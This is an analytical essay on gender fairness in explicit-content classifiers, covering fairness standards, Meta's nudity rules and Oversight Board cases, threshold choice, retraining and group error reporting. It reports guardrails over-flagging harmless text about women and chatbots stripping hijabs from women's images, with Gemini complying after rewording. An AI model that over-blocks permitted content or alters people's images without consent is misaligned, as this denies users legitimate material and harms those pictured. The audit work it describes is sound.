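A developer who has balanced the training images still has to decide what treating women and men alike would mean. At least four standards are possible, and a classifier can meet one while failing another.

### Four standards

Under the standard of *the same rule in words*, a category's definition must not depend on the gender of the person pictured. Google Cloud's definition of "racy" meets this standard, but Hive's definition of "explicit" does not. The standard assumes that a feature deserves the same label on everybody. It also does not account for how often a rule applies to each group, so a ban on miniskirts would meet it even though the ban would mostly affect women.

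*Equal error rates* means that the classifier makes mistakes on women's and men's pictures equally often, judged by whatever rule the developer has chosen. For safe pictures,

P(flag | safe, woman) = P(flag | safe, man),

and the same must hold for explicit pictures. Researchers on algorithmic fairness call this equalised odds. It takes for granted that the rule is acceptable and that the reference labels follow it.

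*Equal scores for matched images* means that a classifier gives the same score to a woman and a man who differ in no relevant way. To apply this standard, an auditor must already know which differences are relevant. Photographs of a bare-chested woman and a bare-chested man in the same pose are a matched pair only if their chests count as the same feature. Otherwise, a gap in their scores does not prove unequal treatment.

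The *equal flag rates* standard, also called demographic parity, requires the classifier to flag the same share of women's pictures as of men's. It assumes either that both groups post explicit pictures equally often or that any difference in what they post should not affect the outcome. A developer could meet the standard by wrongly flagging more of men's pictures.

Equal error rates and equal flag rates are usually incompatible. Suppose a classifier catches a share T of the explicit pictures in each group and wrongly flags a share P of the safe ones. If explicit pictures make up a share e_W of the women's pictures and e_M of the men's, the gap in flag rates is

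F_W − F_M = (e_W − e_M)(T − P).

This is zero only if the two groups have the same share of explicit pictures, or if T equals P, in which case the classifier is no better than chance.

### The same bare chests under three rules

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, 100 of the women and 400 of the men are bare-chested, and nothing else could count as nudity. The table shows what a perfect classifier would do under three rules.

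| What counts as nudity | Women flagged | Men flagged | Mistakes | Same rule in words | Equal scores for a bare-chested man and woman | Equal flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female chests only | 10% | 0% | None | No | No | No |
| All chests | 10% | 40% | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| No chests | 0% | 0% | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

We cannot use an accuracy test to choose between these rules, because each rule determines its own reference labels. The classifier that flags only female chests is 100% accurate when scored with labels from its own rule. The same classifier is 80% accurate when scored with labels from the all-chests rule, because it misses 400 men. It is 95% accurate when scored with labels from the no-chests rule, with a false positive rate of 10% for women and zero for men.

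The no-chests rule meets every standard in the table, but so would a classifier that never flagged anything. The standards compare two groups and don't measure whether a platform removes what it should.

Equalizing the flag rates can also recreate the inequality it was meant to remove. Under the all-chests rule, the developer could lower the men's rate to 10% by letting 300 of the 400 bare-chested men through. Every bare-chested woman would then be flagged, but only one in four bare-chested men would be.

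Neutral treatment is easier to define for images of dressed people than for images of bare chests, where values are more in dispute. Neither Google's nor Microsoft's definition of "racy" calls for a stricter label when a woman wears gym clothes or shows a pregnant belly, so a company that sells such a classifier has little basis for rejecting equal scores for matched images.

### The Oversight Board's decision on Meta's nudity rule

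The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) concerns two Instagram posts by an American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. In one picture, both were bare-chested with tape over their nipples. In the other, one of them was bare-chested and covered their nipples with their hands. The captions discussed transgender healthcare and asked for donations towards one partner's surgery for a flatter chest.

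Human reviewers left the first post up after three users had reported it, then removed it after a fourth report. They left the second post up twice, then removed it when Meta's software flagged it a third time. The nudity classifier raised the last two of those flags, although no nipple was visible. Meta's official reason for both removals was sexual solicitation. Under its internal guidance, covered breasts counted as a suggestive pose, and a link to a fundraising page could count as an offer. After the Board took up the cases, Meta called the removals errors and restored the posts.

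Repeated review makes a mistaken removal more likely. If each reviewer wrongly removes a harmless post with probability r, and the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one of n reviews removes it is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

If each review has a 5% chance of ending in a mistaken removal, the chance of at least one mistaken removal in four independent reviews is 18.5%. A classifier that flags women's pictures more often than men's can therefore cause more mistaken removals of women's pictures, even if the reviewers are impartial.

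The Board objected that the nudity policy was unworkable as well as discriminatory. Reviewers had to judge the sex of a body from its appearance, then the person's gender identity, and then check whether any of a long list of exceptions applied. Internal guidance added at least 18 more factors about nipples, including the extent of surgical scars. When in doubt, reviewers applied the stricter rule for women, a practice Meta called the "default to female principle". The same picture of a bare chest could be forbidden if a woman posted it and permitted if the poster identified as non-binary.

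Some of the Board's statistical evidence is weaker than its legal reasoning. Witt and colleagues found that up to 22% of apparently permitted images had disappeared, whether Instagram or their owners removed them, but the Board cited this figure as the share of removed images of women that were false positives. The Board also noted that Instagram had reversed 21% of the nudity removals that users appealed between April and June 2022, which is a sign of frequent mistakes but not of a gap between women and men.

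The Board recommended that Meta adopt clear, objective criteria for nudity that do not discriminate by sex or gender, after a full assessment of the effects on human rights. It did not tell Meta to allow all bare chests, and its members disagreed about whether it should. Some wanted a rule that ignored sex. Others agreed in principle but doubted that Meta could control non-consensual images without distinguishing by sex. A third group held that human rights law allows distinctions based on reasonable and objective criteria, and that a sex-neutral rule could cause other harms.

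Meta said in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*, updated in June 2023, that it would implement the recommendation "in part", through an internal review. It argued that allowing all nudity would risk severe harm to privacy and dignity, and that women and non-binary people might suffer most. It said this conclusion came from its past policy work, but gave no figures.

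Such recommendations do not bind Meta, and in October 2026 Meta still prohibited most pictures of visible female nipples. In 2023 its policy made an exception for pictures of nipples in the context of gender confirmation surgery, but Meta now shows these only to adults, behind a warning.

### The case for a separate rule for women

A platform can defend separate standards for women and men by citing laws that define nudity differently for each, although American courts disagree about some of those laws. It can also point out that many people who are unbothered by a shirtless man would be surprised to find a topless woman in their feed, perhaps while they are at work or with a child.

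Meta's public policy gives viewers' sensitivity as a reason, but the company told the Oversight Board that the policy "is not ultimately based on this aim", because moral standards differ too widely between cultures. A platform can also respect viewers' wishes without removing anything, by using warning screens, age limits or settings that let people choose. These options are a good argument against a ban, but putting warnings only on women's pictures would still treat women and men differently, though less severely.

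Protection against the sharing of images without consent is a more serious reason to ban topless pictures of women. The Board quotes a United Nations report according to which 90% of the victims of such sharing are women. A moderator usually cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication, and by the time the woman pictured finds and reports it, many people may have copied it. A ban stops some of these images before anyone complains.

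The 90% figure describes the victims, however, and does not measure what share of topless pictures of women are non-consensual. That share determines how many consensual pictures a ban would remove for each non-consensual one. If it were 2%, a ban would remove 98 consensual pictures for every two non-consensual ones. If reports and image-matching software already caught one of those two, the ban would prevent one further harm for every 98 consensual pictures it removed. A platform could still think this worthwhile, because a victim can suffer far more harm than someone who loses a post. But Meta's response includes neither the share of pictures that are non-consensual nor the share of those that its other systems catch, so outsiders cannot check its argument.

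A nudity rule also misses abuse that involves no nudity. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) describes a video that impersonated a woman and showed her adjusting a close-fitting dress. Meta decided the video did not break its nudity policy and left it up for adults. In a decision on this kind of content, the Oversight Board recommended treating AI-generated sexualised impersonation of a real person as a sign that consent is missing. Rules about consent also lead to mistakes. In another decision, the Board found that Meta had wrongly used its ban on "creepshots", sexualised pictures taken without the subject's knowledge, to remove a post about the harassment of women on public transport.

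#### Local norms

Defenders of a separate rule can argue that it follows the custom in most places where a platform operates. Meta told the Oversight Board that nude images could expose people to harassment in countries where such pictures cause offence. But local norms also count against a single worldwide rule. The Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) describes an Instagram photograph of two bare-chested Himba women in Namibia, whose people do not regard such nudity as inherently sexual. A nudity classifier removed the photograph, and a human reviewer confirmed the removal.

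The Board considered this photograph together with three other posts. Meta had also removed a video of Himba people dancing, but had left up a Brazilian political party's picture of Yanomami women and a German newspaper's picture of a woman from the Karo people of Ethiopia. The party and the newspaper belonged to a programme that gives selected accounts extra review, including access to specialists who can grant exceptions. The people who shared the Himba posts did not have that access.

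The Board restored both Himba posts and ordered the newspaper's post removed. The newspaper had used the Karo woman's picture to illustrate an article about Maya villagers, who have no comparable custom. A majority thought this misrepresented her, while a minority thought it was a harmless mix-up. The nudity was much the same in all four posts, so the members were weighing consent and context, which a classifier given only the picture cannot weigh.

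The Board asked Meta to publish its exception for bare-chested Indigenous women, and suggested that reviewers look for signs such as body paint, jewellery and hashtags before referring a post to specialists. According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, the company was still assessing feasibility in June 2026. Such an exception would reduce the harm to the Himba, but bare-chested women from elsewhere would still be subject to the ban.

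### The case against a separate rule

The main objection is that the rule treats women's bodies as sexual by default. A woman needs a recognised purpose, such as breastfeeding or protest, to show her chest, and a man does not. Margaret Mitchell told The Guardian that classifiers biased in this way spread the idea that women must cover themselves more than men, because people get used to seeing women covered. One reply is that unequal risks can justify unequal treatment. A platform that relies on this reply should be able to show that the rule reduces the risk and that a less restrictive measure would not work as well.

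The rule also affects women's work. Bec Wood, who photographs pregnancy and birth, now hides nipples in her pictures because she fears losing her account, which has more than 13,000 followers. She said 2022 was the worst year for her business. Carolina Are, a researcher on content moderation who also teaches pole dancing, found in 2019 that her pictures no longer appeared under #FemaleFitness. Pictures of bare-chested men still appeared under #MaleFitness.

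These are individual accounts, and they involve different problems. Wood's self-censorship follows directly from the ban on female nipples. Are's pictures showed exercise, so a sex-neutral nipple rule might not have helped her, but giving matched images of women and men equal scores might have.

Health information is restricted for a similar mix of reasons. An Australian HIV organisation told the Oversight Board that it now words its posts to avoid removal rather than to best reach its audience. A researcher reported that Meta's moderation had harmed nine of the twelve sexual-health organisations she interviewed. Both comments concerned the solicitation policy, so changing the nudity rule would solve only part of the problem. The nudity rule does make exceptions for medical pictures, but these help only when reviewers and classifiers recognise a picture as medical.

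A rule with two classes is hard to apply to people who fit neither. Meta's guidance permitted nipples in an explicitly non-binary context "regardless of size or shape of breast", so the decision depended on the caption or profile. If developers copy the default-to-female principle into a classifier's training labels, the classifier will learn to flag ambiguous chests. A developer could base the rule on anatomy instead of identity, but would then have to specify how large a breast must be before the rule covers its nipple.

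Counting every bare chest as explicit, or none, would avoid this difficulty. Counting all of them would burden many men for little apparent benefit, while counting none would give up whatever protection the ban provides against non-consensual images. Measuring that protection could greatly narrow the disagreement but wouldn't end it, because people can agree on the measurements and still differ over how much unequal treatment a given reduction in harm would justify.

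### What a rule about skin leaves out

Some developers may hope to avoid the dispute by measuring bare skin and ignoring gender. The results of a test The Guardian ran in autumn 2026 illustrate what such a rule omits. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026), the journalists asked four chatbots to remove either a hijab or a dress from AI-generated portraits of women.

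OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok removed the hijab but refused to remove the dress, though Grok offered to replace the dress with underwear. Google's Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab, but produced a picture without it when asked to make the woman look more "western". Anthropic's Claude could not edit images, and answered that it would refuse even if it could.

ChatGPT's explanation was that removing a dress "would expose the person's body", while removing a hijab only changes a head covering. A chatbot's explanation is not reliable evidence of what caused its behaviour, but this one is a clear description of how a skin-based rule works. Removing a hijab would barely change the skin-exposure ratio, because the edit mostly replaces clothing with hair, and neither counts as exposed skin. For a woman who covers her hair for religious reasons, the edit may still be a serious violation.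 A rule that treats hair as neutral and the torso as private reflects one community's idea of modesty.

The journalists began their test after a French member of parliament, Julien Odoul, shared a photograph of a real Muslim woman that had been altered to show her without her hijab and long-sleeved dress. The software used to alter it is unknown. Software can also remove a hijab when nobody seems to have requested the change. In Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reported uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services, 22 of which replaced the hijab with generated hair.

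These were tests of image editing, so their relevance to classifiers is limited. A picture of a woman with uncovered hair is ordinary, and flagging it would be absurd. The wrong is changing her picture without her agreement. An editing service can compare the picture before and after and refuse the change, but a classifier that receives only the result cannot detect the change.

### Weighing removal against keeping

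A platform that cannot find a neutral rule can still compare the harm of keeping a picture with the harm of removing it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) called for weighing both harms in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, an audit of text. They tested four filters that remove sentences from training collections and three guardrails, models that block unsafe prompts or answers. The table gives the results for the guardrails and for one filter, a list of sexual words.

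| System | Flagged sentences mentioning men | Flagged sentences mentioning women |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% |
| List of sexual words | 47.3% | 61.4% |

All four systems flagged mentions of women more often. However, the figures come from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they do not describe the web in general. They also measure only how often sentences were flagged, so part of the gap could come from differences in the sentences themselves.

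Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences. They said whether they would remove each one and could describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so these percentages do not estimate the systems' usual error rates. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the decisions, with a kappa of only 0.46.

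The annotators' most common reason for keeping a sentence, given in 76 cases, was that it contained practical information, such as how doctors examine warts. On sex work, they marked 41 sentences for removal because these treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible. The first group included an advertisement for webcam performers, and the second included one for escorts in Hyderabad. Asking about both harms made the annotators' values explicit, but their decisions were still inconsistent.

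The same comparison can guide the choice of a threshold. Let p be the probability that a picture belongs to the forbidden category, K the harm of keeping a picture that does, and R the harm of removing one that does not. Removal does less harm on average when pK is greater than (1 − p)R, or

p > R / (R + K).

If scores can be read as probabilities, Bluesky's threshold of 0.98 for underwear makes sense when wrongly labelling a picture is 49 times as harmful as missing one that should be labelled. Stability AI's threshold of 0.1 for training data makes sense when keeping an explicit picture is nine times as harmful as losing a safe one. Every threshold implies a ratio of this kind, even if neither company reasoned this way.

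The harms may also differ between women and men. A developer persuaded by the argument about non-consensual images would set K higher for nude pictures of women and so choose a lower threshold for them. This would tend to raise women's false positive rate and break the standard of equal error rates. Breast-examination pictures need a higher threshold, because losing health information makes R high.

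Complaints are a poor measure of either harm. People who object to a picture can report it, but users may not know they have been shadowbanned. A company that estimates R from complaints will therefore tend to set it too low.

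## Revising the specification and the model, and checking the result

A developer who has settled on a rule can repair a classifier by changing the definition, the labels, the training images or the threshold. Each change removes only the part of the gap that arises at that stage. To find where the gap arises, the developer can have annotators label matched pictures of women and men under the written rule, then compare their labels with the classifier's scores.

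| New labels on matched pictures | Scores on the same pictures | Likely source of the gap | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ, as the rule requires | Differ | The definition | Change the rule |
| Differ, although the rule treats both alike | Differ | The instructions or the annotators | Rewrite the instructions and relabel |
| Same | Differ | The training images, their old labels or the encoder | Rebalance, add matched pairs and retrain |
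| Same | Same | What ordinary pictures of women and men show | Reconsider which features the rule counts, or change nothing |

### Splitting one score into several observations

A single "racy" score does not show which feature of a picture raised it. A developer can instead have annotators record separate observations, such as which body parts are visible, whether anyone is performing a sexual act, and whether the setting is medical or artistic. The developer then applies a written policy to these observations to reach a decision.

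Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built a collection of test images this way. Their observations for nudity include exposed body parts, sexual suggestion and fetish gear, and a program applies the policy to them. A simple policy of this kind might be

flag = act OR intent OR (nudity AND NOT medical AND NOT art).

The breast-examination photograph that Microsoft's tool rated as explicitly sexual would pass, because nudity in a medical setting is exempt. A platform that no longer wanted to exempt art could delete the term for art, and the labels would change without anyone looking at the pictures again.

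Bluesky could also use separate observations to fix the sports-bra problem in its published rules without retraining. Those rules use Hive's broad class for female underwear, which includes sports bras. Hive's narrower "bra" class excludes them, and its "panties" class excludes clothing worn for sport. If Bluesky used these two classes instead, a photo of a woman lifting weights in a sports bra and leggings should receive no label. These classes leave out one-piece lingerie, so Bluesky would need to add Hive's classes for bodysuits and negligees to keep covering it.

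Some observations still depend on the annotators' judgment after the score is split. Labelling "intent" or "sexual suggestion" requires much the same judgment as labelling "racy" did, and an annotator who finds a woman's pose provocative will now record that as an observation. Annotators can agree closely and still do this. Song and colleagues used three vision-language models as annotators, and all three gave the same answer for 97.5% of 475,569 entries, but many of those entries were probably easy, and models trained on similar data can share a bias.

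False alarms also add up when a policy flags a picture for any one of several observations. If the observations go wrong independently at rates f₁ to f_k, the policy's false positive rate is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_k).

If five observations are each wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one is wrong for 4.9% of pictures. If one of them, such as "suggestive pose", is instead wrong for 6% of women's pictures, the women's rate rises to 9.7% while the men's stays at 4.9%. The gap between women and men remains, but the developer can see which observation causes it.

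### Rebalancing the training images

When gender predicts the label in the training set, the developer can balance women and men within each class. Suppose the explicit class has 900 pictures of women and 100 of men. Giving each picture of a woman a weight of about 0.56 and each picture of a man a weight of 5 makes the two groups count equally. If the developer also balances the neutral class, gender no longer predicts the label overall. OpenAI used similar arithmetic in its reweighting for DALL·E 2, but to restore a collection's original proportions.

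Heavy weights make the training set less informative, because the model learns half of what it knows about the class from 100 pictures. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is each picture's weight. Here it is 360, so for estimating an average the 1,000 weighted pictures are worth about as much as 360 unweighted ones. Collecting more explicit pictures of men avoids this loss, but such pictures are scarcer in the usual sources.

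Even when the totals are balanced, one type of picture, such as beach photographs, can be imbalanced. Matched pairs address this more directly. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to make pairs, changing only the part of an unsafe picture that broke a rule, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. A developer could similarly edit an explicit picture to add clothes to the person. The same face would then appear once in each class and could not help the model tell the two pictures apart. A second kind of pair would show a woman and a man in the same clothes and pose, with the same label.

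To stop the model from relying on traces of editing, the developer should make harmless edits to the explicit pictures too, such as changing the colour of a wall.

How the training program uses the pairs also matters. Song and colleagues trained their model on pictures that one policy allowed and another blocked, and added the penalty

max(0, m − [s⁺ − s⁻]),

where s⁺ is the model's "block" score under the stricter policy, s⁻ its score under the more lenient one, and m the gap the researchers wanted between them. When they left out this penalty, the larger model's average F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.59. For gender, the penalty would have to pull scores together instead of pushing them apart, for example by adding |s(W) − s(M)| for each matched woman and man. The experiment did not test that version.

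Rebalancing the training images does not correct their labels. If annotators labelled women's gym photographs racy and men's safe, a balanced collection will still contain those labels, and a model trained on matched pairs with those labels will learn the double standard more precisely. Rebalancing also will not change a rule that treats women's nipples differently from men's.

### Separate thresholds for women and men

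It takes less work to keep the model unchanged and set different thresholds for pictures of women and men. In the earlier example, where women were 90% of the explicit class and 40% of the neutral class, a picture with no other evidence scored 0.69 if it showed a woman and 0.14 if it showed a man. Using these scores as thresholds would cancel the effect of gender exactly.

The service would then have to determine the gender of everyone pictured, and its mistakes would have serious consequences. If it took a woman for a man, it would apply the threshold of 0.14 and flag her picture even if the other features were ten times as common in neutral pictures as in explicit ones. If it took a man for a woman, it would pass his picture even if the other features were ten times as common in explicit pictures as in neutral ones. It is also unclear which threshold should apply to a couple, a torso without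 a face, or a person who is neither a woman nor a man. Some users would object to a platform guessing their gender.

Separate thresholds may also be illegal in some settings because they treat people differently by sex. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for women and men on employment tests. That ban does not cover photographs on a social network, but it shows that lawmakers may reject such corrections even when they are meant to be fair. Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits service providers from treating people less favourably because of sex. A man whose picture was hidden with a score of 0.2, while a woman's was shown with a score of 0.6, might try to rely on it. The platform could answer that the two scores reflect different amounts of evidence, and that a single threshold would treat people unequally. It is uncertain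 whether a court would accept this.

Even where the law allows separate thresholds for women and men, they do not help the model distinguish a woman's harmless picture from an explicit one. If a bra raises a picture's score as much as nudity does, a threshold high enough to allow pictures of women in bras will also allow some nudity. With one threshold per group, a developer can equalise either the false positive rates or the miss rates, but seldom both.

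### Two repairs tested on artistic nudes

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* tested two repairs on a related problem, classifiers that mistake art for pornography. The researchers used three freely available classifiers: NudeNet, OpenNSFW2, which Yahoo uses, and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble. They ran them on three collections:

- 3,173 nudes from WikiArt
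- 143 works by almost 80 contemporary artists that social media platforms had censored, supplied by the campaign group Don't Delete Art
- 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit

They counted all the art as safe, so every flag on it was a false positive.

| Share flagged | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiArt, female nudes | 8.3% | 35.0% | 7.7% |
| WikiArt, male nudes | 5.5% | 35.7% | 4.5% |
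| Censored contemporary art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones, at about 1.5 and 1.7 times the rate respectively. OpenNSFW2 had no such gap overall, but it wrongly flagged more than a third of both the female and the male nudes. Private Detector's low error rates on art are less impressive because it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography.

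All three classifiers flagged 81 of the WikiArt pictures, 75 of which showed at least one woman. Style also mattered, since 11 of the 81 were by Zinaida Serebriakova, who had 53 works in the collection, and three were by Amedeo Modigliani, who had 54.

#### Fine-tuning

The first repair was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. The researchers used most of the WikiArt and Reddit pictures for training and kept 145 from each source for testing. They retrained only the last layer of NudeNet and OpenNSFW2, but all of Private Detector.

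All three classifiers were then correct on more than 95% of the held-out WikiArt and Reddit pictures. They did much worse on the censored art, which was not used in training.

| Censored art correctly passed | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Private Detector | 78.5% | 57.9% |

The researchers concluded that visual information alone may not be enough to separate art from pornography. Another possible explanation is that the models learned to tell paintings from photographs, since WikiArt consists largely of older art and the pornography came from recent Reddit posts. About two-thirds of the censored works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, which fits this explanation. A developer who retrained a classifier on harmless pictures of women from one source could similarly teach it to recognise the source instead of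 the content.

#### Adding words

The second repair used CLIP without any further training. The researchers wrote five phrases for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity", and five for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity". They used CLIP to compare each picture with the phrases, then classified the picture by a weighted vote in which the closest phrases counted most.

With all ten phrases, this method correctly passed 84.7% of the censored art and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes, better than any of the original classifiers. But it missed 17.2% of the pornography, whereas NudeNet missed 4%. Most of the pictures it missed showed women in refined poses and lighting.

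The researchers describe the method as adding context, but they gave CLIP the same ten phrases for every picture and no information about who had made a particular work or why. The phrases described the two categories, so the method is closer to redefining those categories than to supplying an artist's statement. Developers can change the phrases easily, but CLIP's own associations between women and sexual words remain.

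The main results for both repairs combine women and men, so they show that art can become less likely to be flagged, but not whether the gap in flagging between female and male nudes narrowed.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Some newer models receive the policy along with each item they judge, so a platform can change a rule by editing the policy's text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two such models, which the company released in October 2025 for anyone to download. Both reason about the policy before deciding and can show that reasoning.

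Both models read only text, so they cannot classify a photograph directly. A developer could still have an image model describe the picture and then have gpt-oss-safeguard apply the policy to that description. If the description left out gender, a woman's face could not affect gpt-oss-safeguard's decision. However, the image model could still describe women's poses differently from men's, and a policy about female nipples would require the description to mention gender.

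OpenAI tested the models with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model. OpenAI's internal version scored 52.2%. The company warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate.

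These models are also slow and expensive to run on everything users post, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what its internal model examines. This can preserve a gap between women and men. Suppose LAION's detector makes the first selection and wrongly flags 18.53% of harmless pictures of women and 0.66% of those of men, as it did on Google's captioned pictures. If the second model clears 90% of the harmless pictures it receives, for women and men alike, the final false positive rates are 1.85% and 0.07%. Far fewer pictures are wrongly flagged, but the rate for women is still 28 times the rate for men.

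#### Whether a new policy changes the decision

Other models take a written policy and an image as input. *SafeVision* (2025), for example, presents a model that accepts new categories in its prompt, which reduces the need for retraining. However, such models may not follow the policy they are given.

Piao and colleagues tested this with five policies, from one that allowed almost everything to one that banned kissing. The share of test pictures that counted as unsafe rose from zero under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. Guard models trained under a single policy did much worse when the policy changed.

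Song and colleagues measured the problem on 265 pictures. They matched each picture with several policies, almost always including some that allowed it and some that blocked it. Their Policy Shift Score counts a pair of policies as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.20 | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 18.8% |
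| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.71 | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 0.77 | 72.1% |

A model can get a fairly high F1 score while ignoring the policy. If half the correct answers are "block", a model that blocks everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67 but a Policy Shift Score of zero. On one half of the benchmark, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B came close to this, with an F1 of 0.66 and a Policy Shift Score of 2%. The researchers' own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, did best, but they had trained it for this task. Newer general-purpose models may well do better than those in the table.

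#### Tests for a gap between women and men

There seems to be no published test of gpt-oss-safeguard or PolicyShiftGuard for a gender gap in judging sexual content. OpenAI's report includes one bias test, BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions. The larger model answered 93% of the ambiguous questions correctly, up from 87% for the model it was based on, but answering such questions is a different task from labelling content. The closest evidence is Zawadzka and Głomb's comparison of general vision-language models, in which some were stricter with women's pictures and others with men's.

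A tester could easily adapt Song and colleagues' method by giving a model matched pictures of women and men in swimwear, first under a policy that forbids swimwear and then under one that allows it. If the model blocked every picture under the first policy, but under the second allowed 90% of the pictures of men and 70% of the pictures of women, it would be applying a stricter standard to women than the policy requires.

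### An acceptance test

Before releasing a repaired classifier, a developer should check it in a fixed order, so that nobody can adjust the standard to suit the result.

1. Fix the rule. Write down the definition, the exceptions, the threshold and the largest acceptable gap before anyone sees a score.
2. Label a balanced test set under that rule. It needs safe and explicit pictures of both women and men, with similar clothing and activities, from sources that did not supply the training images. The annotators should not see the classifier's scores.
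3. Compare false positives and misses for women and men. A developer who checks only false positives could pass a classifier that has simply stopped detecting explicit pictures of women.
4. Run matched pairs, including pairs that add or remove a garment, as in Mauro's bra test.
5. Review borderline cases, meaning pictures that divided the annotators or scored close to the threshold. If many of them turn on the same question, the rule needs another sentence, and the test starts again with new labels.
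6. Publish the rule, the error rates for each group and the number of pictures behind each rate.

Passing this test shows only that the classifier follows its rule equally well for women and men. Whether the rule is fair depends on which of the four standards of neutral treatment the developer has chosen.

#### How many pictures the test needs

False positives are rare in a good classifier, so a small test set can easily miss a gap. To compare rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), each group needs about

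n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

pictures. For rates of 1% and 2%, this is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 safe pictures of women and 2,300 of men.

| Rates to tell apart | Pictures per group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,100 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |

The same formula applies to misses, but the pictures have to be explicit. To tell a 10% miss rate from a 15% one, a developer needs about 680 explicit pictures of women and 680 of men. Several pictures of the same person provide less information than the same number of pictures of different people, so the number needed is often higher.

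Finding no significant difference does not show that the rates are equal. If the classifier flags exactly 1% of 2,300 safe pictures in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.6 to +0.6 percentage points. The developer can instead require the whole interval to lie within the limit set in the first step. With a limit of one point and this many pictures, a classifier whose true rates are both 1% would pass about 85% of the time.

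Errors in the reference labels can affect the result as much as the number of pictures does. In a blind check of Song and colleagues' benchmark, people who read the policies reached 88% accuracy on one half and 90% on the other. If 1% of the "safe" pictures of women were actually explicit under the rule, and the classifier flagged 90% of them, these correct decisions would add 0.9 percentage points to the apparent false positive rate for women, almost as much as the gap the test is meant to detect.

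Rechecking every "safe" picture that the classifier flagged takes little work, since a 2% flag rate among 2,300 pictures produces only 46. Reviewers should recheck a random sample of unflagged pictures at the same time, without knowing which pictures were flagged. If they rechecked only the flagged ones, every correction would make the classifier look better.

If a developer keeps adjusting a failing model and retesting it on the same pictures, the model will eventually pass because it has been fitted to those pictures. The final check therefore needs pictures that nobody has used before.

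### Publishing error rates by group

On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published an example of such reporting, a model card for its new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. A model card explains how a developer built a model, what it is for and how well it works. This one reports performance by estimated age, race and sex. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), five researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, welcomed it as the first of its kind in child safety.

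The card showed a large gap between racial groups that a single overall figure would have hidden. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other groups. It missed about 38.7% of the images in the first group, 2.5 to 4 times the rate in the others. If the test images resemble real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

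The harm here comes from misses, but most audits of explicit-content classifiers have measured false alarms. A model card for such a classifier would need to report both kinds of error and explain how the developer assigned people to groups. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance, which an image model responds to.

Publishing an audit can lead companies to fix their software. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that guesses gender from faces. It found almost no errors for lighter-skinned men and error rates above 30% for darker-skinned women. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the companies named in the audit then updated their products and substantially reduced the gaps.

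However, companies have a reason not to publish their error rates, because the first to do so invites criticism and perhaps lawsuits. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that OpenAI should now investigate the cause of its gap and show improvement. Other developers of child-safety classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether those tools protect Black children any better.
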